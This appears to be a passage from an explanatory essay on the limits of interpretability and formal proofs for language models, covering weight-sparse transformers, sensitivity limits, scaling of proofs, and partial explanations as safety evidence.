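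Developers could instead train models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues set nearly all of a transformer's weights to zero during training. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones with the same abilities. A company might accept this for a small model with a narrow task, but probably not for its main product.

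Another option is to limit how strongly a model can react to small changes in its input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this suits language models poorly. The limits apply to distances between lists of numbers, while the properties people care about concern words. The limits also compound from layer to layer. If each of 30 layers can enlarge a difference by up to 50%, the final difference could be about 190,000 times the original. Much stricter limits would prevent attention from focusing sharply on one token, as it must to copy a pupil's name correctly.

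### Will proofs ever cover a large model?

There are strong reasons to doubt that this method would work on a large language model. A model with 7 billion weights is more than 800,000 times as large as the ones Gross and colleagues studied, and it has many layers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even their method of checking three tokens at a time would involve up to 125 trillion combinations. The method also relies on adding up the separate contributions of the numbers in a list. In a model with several layers, one token can change how a later layer processes another, so the contributions no longer add up. Larger models also have more components with small unexplained effects, and a proof must assume that these effects are as harmful as possible.

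More labour will help with some of this. Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 verification competition, took two months to create, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did most of the programming. AI systems might also search for explanations and write proofs much faster than people can. But faster research won't find a short explanation for why a model's small errors don't accumulate if none exists.

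Partial understanding may be useful even without a proof about the whole model. In the task with four numbers, the first and simplest part of the explanation reduced the number of calculations about four-million-fold and still guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. All the further insights together reduced the calculations by another factor of 16 at most, and the guaranteed accuracy fell by at least 25 percentage points. If large models are similar, a rough explanation of how age affects the choice of words could be useful even if it leaves much else unexplained.

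Understanding can also count as evidence without being part of a proof. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) defines assurance as any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, including scientific understanding as well as tests of behaviour. It lists the opacity of in-context learning and the difficulty of finding circuits in large models as unsolved problems. On this view of assurance, a partly verified explanation is useful if it makes a failure less likely or easier to find, even though nobody can turn it into a precise probability.

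Such an explanation can also improve a statistical guarantee. Suppose a researcher finds a component that responds to the combination of eight profile fields for which the tutor always fails. The developer can then calibrate the tutor separately for pupils with that combination, without proving anything about the component. If the researcher was wrong about the component, the developer has wasted some graded answers, but the guarantee for that group still holds.
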